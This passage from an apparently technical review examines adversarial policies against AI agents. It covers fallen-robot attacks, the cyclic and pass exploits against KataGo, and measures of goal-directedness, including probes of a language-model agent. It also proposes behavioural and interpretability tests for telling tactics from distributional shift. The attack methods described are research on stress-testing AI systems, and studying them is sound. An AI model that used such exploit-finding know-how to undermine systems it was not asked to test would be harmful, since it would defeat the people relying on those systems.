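Measuring over many victims gives a clearer result. Suppose there are 50 victims, each with its own pair of weak postures, and the adversary knows which one it faces. An adversary that always picks a suitable posture scores ln 50, while one that holds the same posture against every victim does exactly as well as a random chooser and scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that observing a system under interventions may help to distinguish its true goals from goals that happen to fit its behaviour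 in one setting.

### Whether the adversary would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper criticises the method of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's actual behaviour and so could classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

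The system has to know about the change or have a chance to learn about it. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90 per cent of trials. If somebody moves it to the left in most trials and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse changes its rule for choosing. Moving the cheese in a single trial doesn't test whether the mouse would adapt, because it has had no chance to learn about the move.

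By this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

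The fallen robot closely fits this description. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the already trained adversary kept following its old rule and lost most of its games. The training process did adapt, producing new adversaries that tripped the retrained runners.

The Go adversary is a less clear case, because its network is fixed but it searches ahead before each move. In some positions where it had failed to capture a ring in time, it found the right move without further training when it simulated KataGo's replies more accurately. This is close to what the criterion requires, since the finished program changed its action when it was given a more accurate prediction of the action's consequences.

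This adaptation has limits because the adversary's network also evaluates positions and suggests moves, and it still reflects the victims it trained against. The pass-adversary also used search, but it lost every game once a rule stopped KataGo from passing too early. That result is consistent with a failure to adapt, though the adversary might have changed its play and still lost. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary to beat the defended KataGo.

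An adversary can use a tactic and still fail the criterion, as the lookup table of correct replies in the four-turn trap does. If somebody reversed the rules so that only the previously wrong replies kept the victim in the trap, the table would still give the old replies, just as the thermostat keeps switching on the rewired heater. On this account, adapting to a change in what its moves accomplish makes something an agent, but merely responding to the victim's latest move does not.

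MacDermott and colleagues object that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how one draws the causal model. The modeler has to label some variables as "mechanisms", the rules that an experimenter could change, but the theory doesn't specify which variables qualify. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with these labels but not in one without them. They also object to having only a yes or no answer. The Go adversary supports this objection because it adapts to some changes and probably not to others.

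### The case against objective measurement

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its premises matter more than others for adversaries.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases in which behaviour cannot affect whether a goal is reached. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. A stone that cannot move does as well as it can, and a mouse beside a black hole ends up inside whichever way it turns. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MEG gives 0 in all these cases, because every policy earns the same and random choice is the only model left. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally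 goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues intend the score to measure evidence of goal-directedness, and a situation in which behaviour makes no difference provides none. The remedy is to observe the system in a different situation.

The premise about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and one can always describe a goal more specifically. The fallen robot's behaviour likewise fits "win", "make the runner fall" and "lie like this". Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. If the robot keeps its posture when the victim no longer falls, its behaviour fits "lie like this" better than "make the runner fall". But no finite set of experiments rules out every alternative, and the proof about intermediate variables shows that MEG often cannot distinguish a means from an end. For adversaries, this may matter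 less than it seems, because one can tell a posture from a tactic without finding a unique goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the formal models fail when agents influence one another. They imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other move. Each mouse's best choice depends on how the other decides, so the diagram contains a loop, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for agents that keep adapting to each other, but it does not arise in the same way when an adversarial policy plays a frozen victim, because the frozen victim makes the game a single-agent problem. Go would still be far too large for an exact computation, and the loop returns if the victim starts learning again.

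Looking inside the system does not avoid these difficulties, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. Both Pelrine and a neural network, for example, have carried out the cyclic attack. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow will find cheese without any internal representation of cheese, just as a robot can hold a posture without representing the victim's weakness.

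To support this part of their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. The weights may still contain that information. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a different type of classifier might have succeeded, although both a linear and a non-linear one failed.

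Xu and Rivera had more success using a network's activations instead of its weights. They fine-tuned versions of a language model, Llama-2-7B, with a training signal from one random word or word fragment in each text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier trained on one set of maths problems could tell these versions apart on another set. They treat a sparse signal as a sign of goal-directedness because an agent that seldom receives a reward has to consider distant consequences. But the classifier may only have learned to recognise a method of training. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related objection that such probes lack exact criteria for what it means to have a goal.

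Their last premise comes from Dennett. If attributing a goal is justified whenever it helps prediction, then several attributions can be equally valid in different contexts, and a score describes the fit between a system and a model instead of a property of the system alone. The toy examples support this, since the posture's score depends on the victim, the list of options and the chosen goal. But once these three things are fixed, the score is ln 50 for every observer, so it is not a matter of opinion.

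The argument therefore succeeds against the idea that an adversary has one true degree of goal-directedness, but it does not show that the measures are useless. Rajcic and Søgaard accept them as tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the methods only where these hold. They propose putting agents in realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour changes under different constraints.

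### Judging actions by the agent's own beliefs

An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and a score based only on behaviour would treat this as weak pursuit of the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistaken beliefs from weak pursuit by examining an agent's internal activations as well as its actions. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, was given a text map of the whole grid and had to navigate to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

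On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Every move was optimal when there were no walls, compared with 67 per cent in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent was not just relying on a preferred direction or layout.

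An object that resembled a goal misled the agent more easily. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Given two equally short paths, it took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues guess that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This resembles Gleave's guess that the robot kicker overreacts to a cue that is useful in normal play.

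To find out how the agent represented the grid, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read the content of each square from the agent's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, the probe identified the content correctly about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Accuracy dropped from about 75 to 60 per cent after the agent had reasoned about its move, perhaps because its activations then represented the next action more than the map.

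Arghal and colleagues then compared each move with the best move on the decoded map, and on average 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the decoded one, and they attribute a substantial share of the agent's failures to inaccurate beliefs. The 58 per cent figure is hard to interpret alone because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open ground, so a slightly misplaced goal will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The share was 88 per cent on nearly open grids but only 37 per cent in full mazes. The real grid also explained the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map did at almost every grid size and wall density.

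A separate probe used the agent's activations to predict its next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activations after the reasoning and 42 per cent of the time from activations before it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Using the earlier activations, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The agent's activations therefore contain some information about later moves, though not a detailed plan.

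Probes can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the agent's choices only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points they had probed had no effect. They leave open whether the decoded maps causally affect the agent's behaviour.

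Part of this comparison can be made for the Go adversary without a probe, because its designers supplied its predictions of KataGo's moves. The adversary sometimes let a ring escape by delaying the capture after predicting that KataGo would not defend. The delay made sense given that prediction, so those losses are poor evidence that it was not pursuing the capture. The fallen robot's designers supplied no such predictions, so somebody would have to examine its network to find out whether it represents the runner's reactions at all.

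## Behavioural tests that separate the two explanations

Researchers can test how an adversary wins by changing one feature of the contest and seeing whether it still wins. This method is more direct than goal-directedness scores, which do not settle the question. The table lists seven such changes and the result each explanation predicts.

| Test | If the adversary uses a tactic | If it only presents harmful unfamiliar input | Tried on |
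|---|---|---|---|
| Blind the victim | Loses if the tactic works like a feint, but may otherwise keep winning | Loses | Robot games, StarCraft II |
| Play an odd opponent that nobody trained | The odd opponent loses | The odd opponent wins if most unfamiliar input does harm, and loses if only a few kinds do | Robot games, Go |
| Replay the adversary's side of a recorded win | Wins much less often, provided the victim's moves vary | Wins about as often | Not in the main robot study or the main Go study |
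| Swap the victim | Keeps winning if the new victim misjudges the same trap | Keeps winning if the new victim's training had the same gaps | Go programs, versions of KataGo, Lim and Soh's robots |
| Give the adversary more look-ahead | Wins more often if it works out the tactic during play | Little change | Go |
| Improve its forecasts of the victim's moves | Wins more often | Little change | Go |
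| Require it to play sensibly | May keep winning | Loses if only senseless behaviour does harm | Cooperative games |

The first two tests do not settle the question for the robots, because the runner's results against a hidden blocker and a random one are consistent with both a feint and a rare harmful posture. Blinding the victim does not work as a test in Go, because a player who cannot see the opponent's stones cannot play.

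### Replaying a recorded win

A replay comes closest to testing the definition of a tactic, because it removes the adversary's responses to the victim. Gleave and colleagues did not report a replay for the robots, nor did Wang and colleagues for KataGo.

The closest thing to a replay in the Go experiments is a hand-written program that places its stones in a fixed order, filling the board in a spiral. It never beat the defended KataGo. But nobody had selected the spiral for harming an opponent's play, whereas a replay would use a script that had already won once.

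KataGo would be a good subject for this test because it chooses each move at random, with probabilities that depend on how often its search visited each option, so it can play differently in the same position. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo had made about 95 moves by the time its ring could no longer escape. Even if it repeated each of those moves 98 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would recur in only about 15 per cent of games. In the other games, the recorded moves would at some point be replies to moves that KataGo had not made.

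A simple replay could still fail even if the adversary normally wins through a harmful arrangement of stones that requires no responses to KataGo's moves. Once KataGo departs from the recording, it may occupy a point where a recorded move was due, leaving the arrangement incomplete. It would be more informative to replay ten moves, hand the game back to the adversary, and repeat this at different stages. A large drop in the win rate at one stage would show that the adversary's responses matter there.

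Replaying the adversary's recorded motor commands is also difficult with humanoid robots, because they soon lose their balance. An experimenter could instead move the adversary's body directly through its recorded positions.

Such a replay might fail if the adversary has to act at the right moment. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to find the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most and replace the victim's action with a random one. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52 per cent of games without interference, 57 per cent with random actions at random moments, and 79 per cent with random actions at the selected moments.

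If an adversary wins by disturbing the victim at such moments, and the moments come at different times in each game, a replay of its actions would often miss them. A replay of a posture held for the whole game would not depend on timing. The experiment does not show which kind of adversary the robots faced, because the selector overrode the victim's actions directly, which no opponent can do.

Jiang and colleagues then trained an adversary with a bonus for causing large changes in the victim's action through small changes in its observation at the selected moments. The success rate in You Shall Not Pass rose from 80 to 85 per cent. This gain is modest, and the adversary may have learned a posture that works better at those moments instead of learning to recognise them.

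### More look-ahead and better forecasts

Wang and colleagues varied the cyclic-adversary's visits per move while keeping KataGo at 4,096. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Going above 600, the number it had used in training, did not help and may have hurt.

If the adversary worked out its trap during play, as a chess engine works out a combination, more search should have helped, but it didn't. The adversary probably learned the plan over its million or so training games, so its network already favours the right kind of move and the search only has to choose among a few candidates.

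The adversary normally predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. The team also tested changes to this method. One of these changes averages the output of KataGo's network over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo itself does. It made no difference to the win rate, perhaps because it only improves predictions of a player that does not search, while the real opponent was searching.

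An earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, won all its games when it simulated KataGo's search in full and clearly fewer when it did not. The final version was already so successful against KataGo at up to 128 visits that predicting KataGo's moves more accurately did not help.

The final adversary had more room for improvement against stronger search, losing nine of 50 games to KataGo with a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had reached a position from which correct play would certainly have won, then let the ring escape. The team returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and had the adversary choose again, with the same network and 600 visits but a better forecast.

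| Visits simulated for each KataGo reply | Positions in which the adversary found a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

If it had gone on to win all five games, its record would have been 46 wins out of 50 instead of 41. The team also tested the better forecasts in whole games, playing a weaker version of the adversary against KataGo with 8,192 visits. The adversary's win rate tended to rise as it simulated more of KataGo's search, but the rise was uneven and each setting had only 48 games.

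More search reduces the random error in the adversary's estimates, but only a better forecast of KataGo's replies removes the bias. Suppose the adversary can capture a ring now or play elsewhere first. Its forecast gives KataGo a 3 per cent chance of defending, but the real KataGo has searched the position and is certain to defend. With 600 visits the adversary will estimate that waiting is about 97 per cent safe, and 6,000 visits will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

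Looking further ahead may even make matters worse, because the errors accumulate. If the forecast is right about each reply 95 per cent of the time, it is right about ten replies in a row only 60 per cent of the time.

The first result suggests that the adversary does not calculate its trap from scratch during the game. The second shows that its choice of move depends on what it expects KataGo to do next. A tactic requires only the ability to choose moves this way, since even a lookup table can carry one out without looking ahead. Together, the results are consistent with a trap that the adversary learned in training and adjusts to its opponent during play.

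But the pass-adversary, whose wins involve very little tactical play, shows the same pattern. With 200 visits, it won all 160 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won only 15 per cent of games. Giving the adversary more visits did not help, but simulating KataGo's search raised its win rate to 88 per cent. The simulation probably helped it judge when KataGo would pass.

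Sensitivity to forecasts can thus show that an adversary uses predictions of its victim, but not that its early moves depend on later ones to be useful. For the cyclic-adversary, the evidence of this dependence is that it places decoy stones about 170 moves before they become useful.

The timing of the better forecast also matters. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained adversaries for the same four robot games that Gleave and colleagues used. With each adversary they trained an imitator, a second network that learns to predict the victim's actions, so that the adversary could learn about situations it had not yet tried. They report that these adversaries won or drew significantly more often than those from earlier methods. But good predictions during training could lead to a harmful posture as easily as to a tactic. In the five Go positions, the network had finished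 learning and only the forecast changed, so the new moves must have come from the new predictions.

### Swapping the victim

Wang and colleagues also played the cyclic-adversary against two other superhuman Go programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be from about 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent against ELF OpenGo, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

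These rates are low compared with the 97 per cent the adversary achieved against KataGo, but they are far higher than its general skill would predict. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. With that much search, both usually beat KataGo at 128 visits, which is itself roughly superhuman. The best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary plays at a novice's level.

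The programs must therefore share some weakness, but both explanations predict this. All three learned by self-play, so large rings were probably rare in each program's training. The programs may also evaluate rings in the same faulty way.

The many losses are hard to interpret too, because the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves while it played a different program. It could lose because Leela Zero handles rings better than KataGo does, or because the adversary prepares for moves that Leela Zero doesn't make. The second reason is more likely, because people have shown that both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have the weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the cyclic attack, and others have since used it against ELF OpenGo.

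A simple test would be to let the adversary keep its own network but use Leela Zero's network to forecast Leela Zero's replies. If it then won most of its games, wrong forecasts would explain most of its earlier losses. If it still lost, its network must have learned a version of the trap suited to KataGo. Wang and colleagues do not report this experiment.

Transfer also varied between versions of KataGo, which differ only in training time and network size. The cyclic-adversary that beats the newest network also does well against an intermediate network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one. For much of its training, the pass-adversary won more than 90 per cent of games against both the newest and the intermediate networks, but its win rate against the intermediate network fell to about 22 per cent as it continued training against the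 newest.

The team also trained one adversary against each of those two networks. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, at every level of search tested. If a victim's general strength determined the results, both adversaries would have done better against the older network. The team later trained the cyclic-adversary further against a newer KataGo, and the adversary's win rate against its original victim fell from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent.

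Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of the victim network have their own vulnerabilities. These could come from different gaps in what the versions have learned or from different playing habits. The very early network, for example, often escapes the attack because it plays cautiously, probably without recognising the danger. An attack's failure to transfer therefore does not show that the new victim understands the position.

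Partial transfer alone is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. It becomes more useful if an experimenter finds out what the adversary needs to win again. A harmful posture that no longer works has to be replaced, usually through more training. A general trap may work again with only a better forecast of the new opponent, or with a person at the board who can see what the opponent is doing.

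### Requiring the adversary to play sensibly

Some adversaries behave in ways no competent player would. One could test whether a victim still fails when adversaries are barred from such behaviour. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* makes this restriction precise by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

The rule solves a problem in cooperative games, where both players receive the same reward. Suppose two cooks approach each other in a narrow kitchen, and each can keep to one wall or the other. They earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. The second cook can also block the way, in which case both lose 1. If the first cook always keeps to the north wall, an adversary playing the second cook and trained to lower the first cook's score will block the way. This reveals nothing about the first cook, who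 could not have done better by acting differently. The paper calls the adversary's behaviour self-sabotage.

The rule forbids blocking because it is not a best response to any partner. The adversary can still choose the wall that leads to a collision, because that would be the right choice with a partner who kept to the other side. The first cook now scores 0, but could average 0.5 against either choice by learning to choose each wall half the time.

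For a fixed victim, the adversary's problem is

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi',$$

where $u_\nu$ is the victim's expected reward and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Searching through every possible partner is impractical, so the method trains one, called the manipulator. The adversary mainly learns to do well with the manipulator, and the manipulator learns to be the kind of partner that turns the adversary into a bad match for the victim. Leaving out the step sizes, one round of training is

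$$\theta_\alpha' = \theta_\alpha + \nabla_{\theta_\alpha} u_\alpha(\theta_\alpha, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \nabla_{\theta_M} u_\nu(\theta_\alpha', \pi_\nu).$$

Here $\theta_\alpha$ and $\theta_M$ are the weights of the adversary and the manipulator. In the first step, the adversary gets better at working with the manipulator. In the second, the manipulator changes so that what the adversary learns next will hurt the victim more. After training, the researchers keep only the adversary.

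One test of the method used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. The victim's policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise round the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

A second game, STORM, rewards two players for meeting after they have collected coins of the same colour. In the version tested, the players cannot see each other's positions. Without the rule, the adversary collected no coins and every victim scored 0. With the rule, a self-play victim that had earned 0.98 in training still earned 0.96, so the attack revealed almost no weakness in that victim.

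A variant of the method did much better. It adds a helper agent and looks for an adversary with which the helper does well and the victim badly, by maximising

$$u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_{\text{helper}}) - u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

The same victim's score fell to 0.16. The helper's success also shows that cooperation with this adversary was possible, which makes the victim's failure more informative.

These exploits are sensible but not clearly tactical. A cook that always walks anticlockwise would block this victim whether or not it watched the victim. Distributional shift explains the result well, because a victim trained only with copies of itself has seldom met a partner that goes the other way. In STORM, the adversary cannot respond to the victim's position, and the victim cannot be confused by seeing the adversary. The two agents probably just collect different colours, a coordination failure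 that requires neither a trap nor an unfamiliar situation.

The rule has no effect in zero-sum games such as Go, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response to that victim. The victim therefore counts as the required partner. By this standard, a blocker that lies on the floor is sensible as long as no other policy would beat the runner more often. A useful rule for Go would have to exclude the victim as a partner, for example by requiring the adversary to also play well against some other strong opponent. The cyclic-adversary would fail because it loses to amateurs, but Pelrine would pass while using the same attack.

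Jiang and colleagues trained a sumo adversary under something close to a requirement to play sensibly. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write the adversary's reward function and revise it over several rounds of training. The final version for Sumo Humans rewards the adversary for keeping its torso high and upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent. The resulting adversary succeeded in 60 per cent of games, compared with 37 per cent in the same tests for Gleave's method, which rewards only the result, and 51 per cent for Guo's.

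An adversary can therefore do well in sumo even if its reward does not leave it free to lie on the floor, though the new adversary may just be a better wrestler. To call its wins an exploit, we would want to see it lose to opponents that its victim beats, but Jiang and colleagues compare attacks only by their success against the victims.

### How the tests can mislead

The cyclic-adversary won 95.7 per cent of its games at the setting used to test its look-ahead, so extra search could have raised its win rate by at most about four percentage points. The lack of a gain is therefore weaker evidence against look-ahead than it seems, although the win rate may have fallen, which should not happen if search helped. Repeating the test against KataGo with 10 million visits, where the adversary wins 72 per cent of games, would leave more room for improvement.

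A change meant to test one factor often alters others. For example, KataGo loses to the cyclic-adversary less often when it searches more, but this does not necessarily mean that it judges rings better. Wang and colleagues point out three other possible causes. The adversary's forecasts become less accurate, because they assume KataGo does not search. The adversary is also playing under conditions further from those it trained in. Finally, KataGo may form fewer rings for unrelated reasons, which would reduce its losses even if it judged rings no better.

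To remove these causes, the team tested KataGo without the adversary. Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. When KataGo searched these positions for longer, it picked a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. Since no opponent was playing and the ring was already on the board, the improvement must have come from the search.

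The experimenter's choice of fixed positions can bias the result. KataGo had gone wrong in all ten at the original setting, so a change in its play could not lower its score. The same is true of the five positions in which better forecasts corrected the adversary's mistakes. Even a change that only made the adversary's play more random would have turned some of those blunders into good moves. The number corrected rose steadily from none to five, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but five positions are very few. A fairer test would include positions that the adversary had played correctly and count how many it got wrong with the new forecast.

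## What happens inside the victim when it fails

A behavioural test shows whether the victim still loses after some change to the contest, but the same loss can have different internal causes. The victim's whole network may be in a state unlike anything from training, as the density measurements on the robots suggested. Or most of the network may work as usual while one specific quantity comes out wrong. In the first case, many kinds of unfamiliar situation should make the victim play worse, while in the second the adversary has to create the particular feature that triggers the error. Examining the network can help distinguish the two.

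### Pairs of positions that differ by a stone

Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's error by comparing pairs of almost identical boards. One board in each pair contains a complete ring, and in the other the ring is broken or unfinished. To make the second board, they swapped the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or moved one stone by one point. The same groups still live and die, the best move stays the same, and the score changes by at most a point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

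This is hard to explain just by the positions being unusual. One pair uses a hand-built board, which is presumably about as unusual with the ring broken as with it closed. If any unusual position could distort KataGo's evaluation, breaking the ring should make little difference.

One of the other two pairs comes from a game a person played against KataGo, and the other is adapted from a game against the cyclic-adversary. In the adapted pair, the ring is alive and KataGo is winning. In the remaining two pairs, the ring is dead. The team also built a control pair by moving a stone near a ring that was already broken, so neither board had a complete ring.

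KataGo's network processes the board in about 40 successive layers. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid with one number for every point on the board. Wang and colleagues ran the network without search on two boards and subtracted its activations on one from those on the other.

At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the entire board, although the boards in each pair differed by only a stone or two. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly where the ring was alive, and did not stand out in the control pair. The change therefore seems to depend on whether the ring is closed, and moving a stone is not enough to cause it.

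The team also compared nine versions of KataGo on a single position with a dead ring. Four were older than the version they had attacked and four were newer, and the two newest had trained partly on positions with rings. For each layer $\ell$, one of their measures was

$$D_\ell = \frac{\max_i \big|a_{\ell,i}^{\text{other}} - a_{\ell,i}^{\text{attacked}}\big|}{\max_i \big|a_{\ell,i}^{\text{attacked}}\big|},$$

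where $a_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of unit $i$. This is the largest difference between two versions, relative to the largest activation in the attacked one.

All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The newest version then began to diverge, clearly by layer 16 and most strongly from layer 21 or 22. When the team averaged the activations within each channel before comparing the versions, both versions trained on rings separated from the rest after layer 21. At layer 26, the channels that differed most between the attacked version and the newest were the same ones that respond to closing a ring.

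Wang and colleagues infer that the misjudgement arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. They warn that the channels at layer 26 may not be its root cause, since the versions already differ several layers earlier.

Those channels may carry only the network's estimate of who is winning. Closing the ring changes that estimate sharply, so any channel that carries it would change too. The channel would change less when the ring is alive, because KataGo's estimate that it is ahead is then correct, and it would not change in the control pair. The team also found that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, as one would expect if the channels track the advantage of the player to move. This explanation could be tested by checking whether the channels also respond when the lead passes from one player to the other for ordinary reasons.

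The evidence is correlational and comes from three pairs of boards and a control. Nobody copied the two channels' values from a broken ring into a closed one to see whether KataGo then judged the position correctly. Subtracting one board from the other also hides any disturbance present in both. Such a disturbance does little harm by itself, though, because KataGo makes the large misjudgement only when the ring is closed.

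### Certain of winning until the capture

KataGo's own estimate of its chances shows how the error affects a game. In games that the cyclic-adversary wins, this estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues scored each estimate by its cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\ln p_w,$$

where $p_w$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the player who eventually won. An even guess costs 0.69, and giving the winner a 1 per cent chance costs 4.6. In the adversary's wins, KataGo's loss was high for most of the game and came close to its level in self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

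Some of that loss comes from estimates that were reasonable when KataGo made them. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring and won at any time before move 189. Until then, an estimate of 99 per cent was right about the position, though it didn't reflect how KataGo would go on to play. Once KataGo could no longer save the ring, the estimate was wrong about the position too.

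Sometimes the victim's estimate swings back and forth before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, it did so between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

The adversary that beats KataGo by getting it to pass predicts the outcome of their games far more accurately than KataGo does. After its final move in each of 250 such games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent, but it won only 1.2 per cent of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points but lost by 86. The adversary estimated its own chances at 98.6 per cent, very close to its actual win rate. The root mean squared error of the adversary's predicted score was about 1.8 points, compared with 223 for KataGo.

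The adversary's network is modelled on KataGo's, so a network of this kind can learn to evaluate these positions. That supports distributional shift as the explanation for the passing losses. Rings may be harder to learn. The cyclic-adversary sometimes failed to capture a ring when it could have, and Wang and colleagues suggest it may also misevaluate rings somewhat, despite training on a great many of them. Its poor general skill could also explain those failures.

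KataGo's confidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A network has to output a number even for an unfamiliar position, and nothing forces that number towards 50 per cent. KataGo's confidence was just as high in the passing games, where unfamiliarity is the likely cause of failure, as in the games with rings.

### How far search repairs the error

KataGo evaluates rings badly, but it evaluates the board well once the ring is gone. If its search follows a line of play to the capture, the network's estimates at the end of that line can correct the mistake at the start. How much search this takes depends partly on how many moves away the capture is.

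Wang and colleagues measured this on positions from games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win its game. They tested the ten positions described earlier and six more in which the ring could be captured only three moves after that chance. The table shows in how many positions KataGo preferred a winning move.

| Visits | Ten selected positions | Six positions with a three-move gap |
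|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Of the two failures in the first column at 500,000 visits, one was a losing move and the other only postponed the decision. KataGo needed more than a million visits to solve the last of the six short traps, and it found the right move with 2.5 million.

The team then took five positions from games the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits for each, around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against one another.

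The ten positions and the six short traps come from games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained against much less search than the final version. The gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture averaged 6.36 moves in 25 sampled wins by the older version and 8.36 in 25 by the final version. Six of the older version's wins had a three-move gap, but none of the final version's had a gap of less than five. The samples are small, so the true difference between the averages could plausibly be anywhere from about half a move to three and a half moves.

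Two extra moves can make a great difference to a search. Suppose that at each step towards the capture, the search gives a fifth of its visits to the right continuation. Of 500,000 visits,

$$500{,}000 \times 0.2^6 = 32$$

get six moves deep, but only about one gets eight moves deep. Sending 32 visits that far would take 12.5 million in total. On the same assumption, a billion visits would send about 2,560 of them eight moves deep, which ought to be enough to notice a capture. In the five unsolved positions, the capture was probably further away, or the network's policy gave the important moves so little probability that the search hardly tried them.

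Search can make up for the network's error in one position without removing the error. Training rewards wins, and shallow traps stop working against a deep search, so the adversary can learn to set deeper traps without calculating how far ahead KataGo can look.

### A count that goes round the ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed a mechanism for the error in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He was replying to a reader who doubted that rings could fully explain the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which one group surrounds another.

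Wu edited the positions that KataGo misjudges. He kept the inner group surrounded but cut the surrounding stones so that they no longer formed a closed ring. KataGo then evaluated the positions correctly. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. The error appeared only when the ring was closed, as in the pairs that Wang and colleagues built.

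KataGo's network is convolutional. In each layer, the calculation for a point on the board uses only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about distant stones spreads one step at a time. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass subtotals along the stones. For example, if the subtotal from the east is three and the next stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass four to the west.

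A simple version of this rule is

$$m_{i \to j}^{(t+1)} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i) \setminus \{j\}} m_{k \to i}^{(t)}.$$

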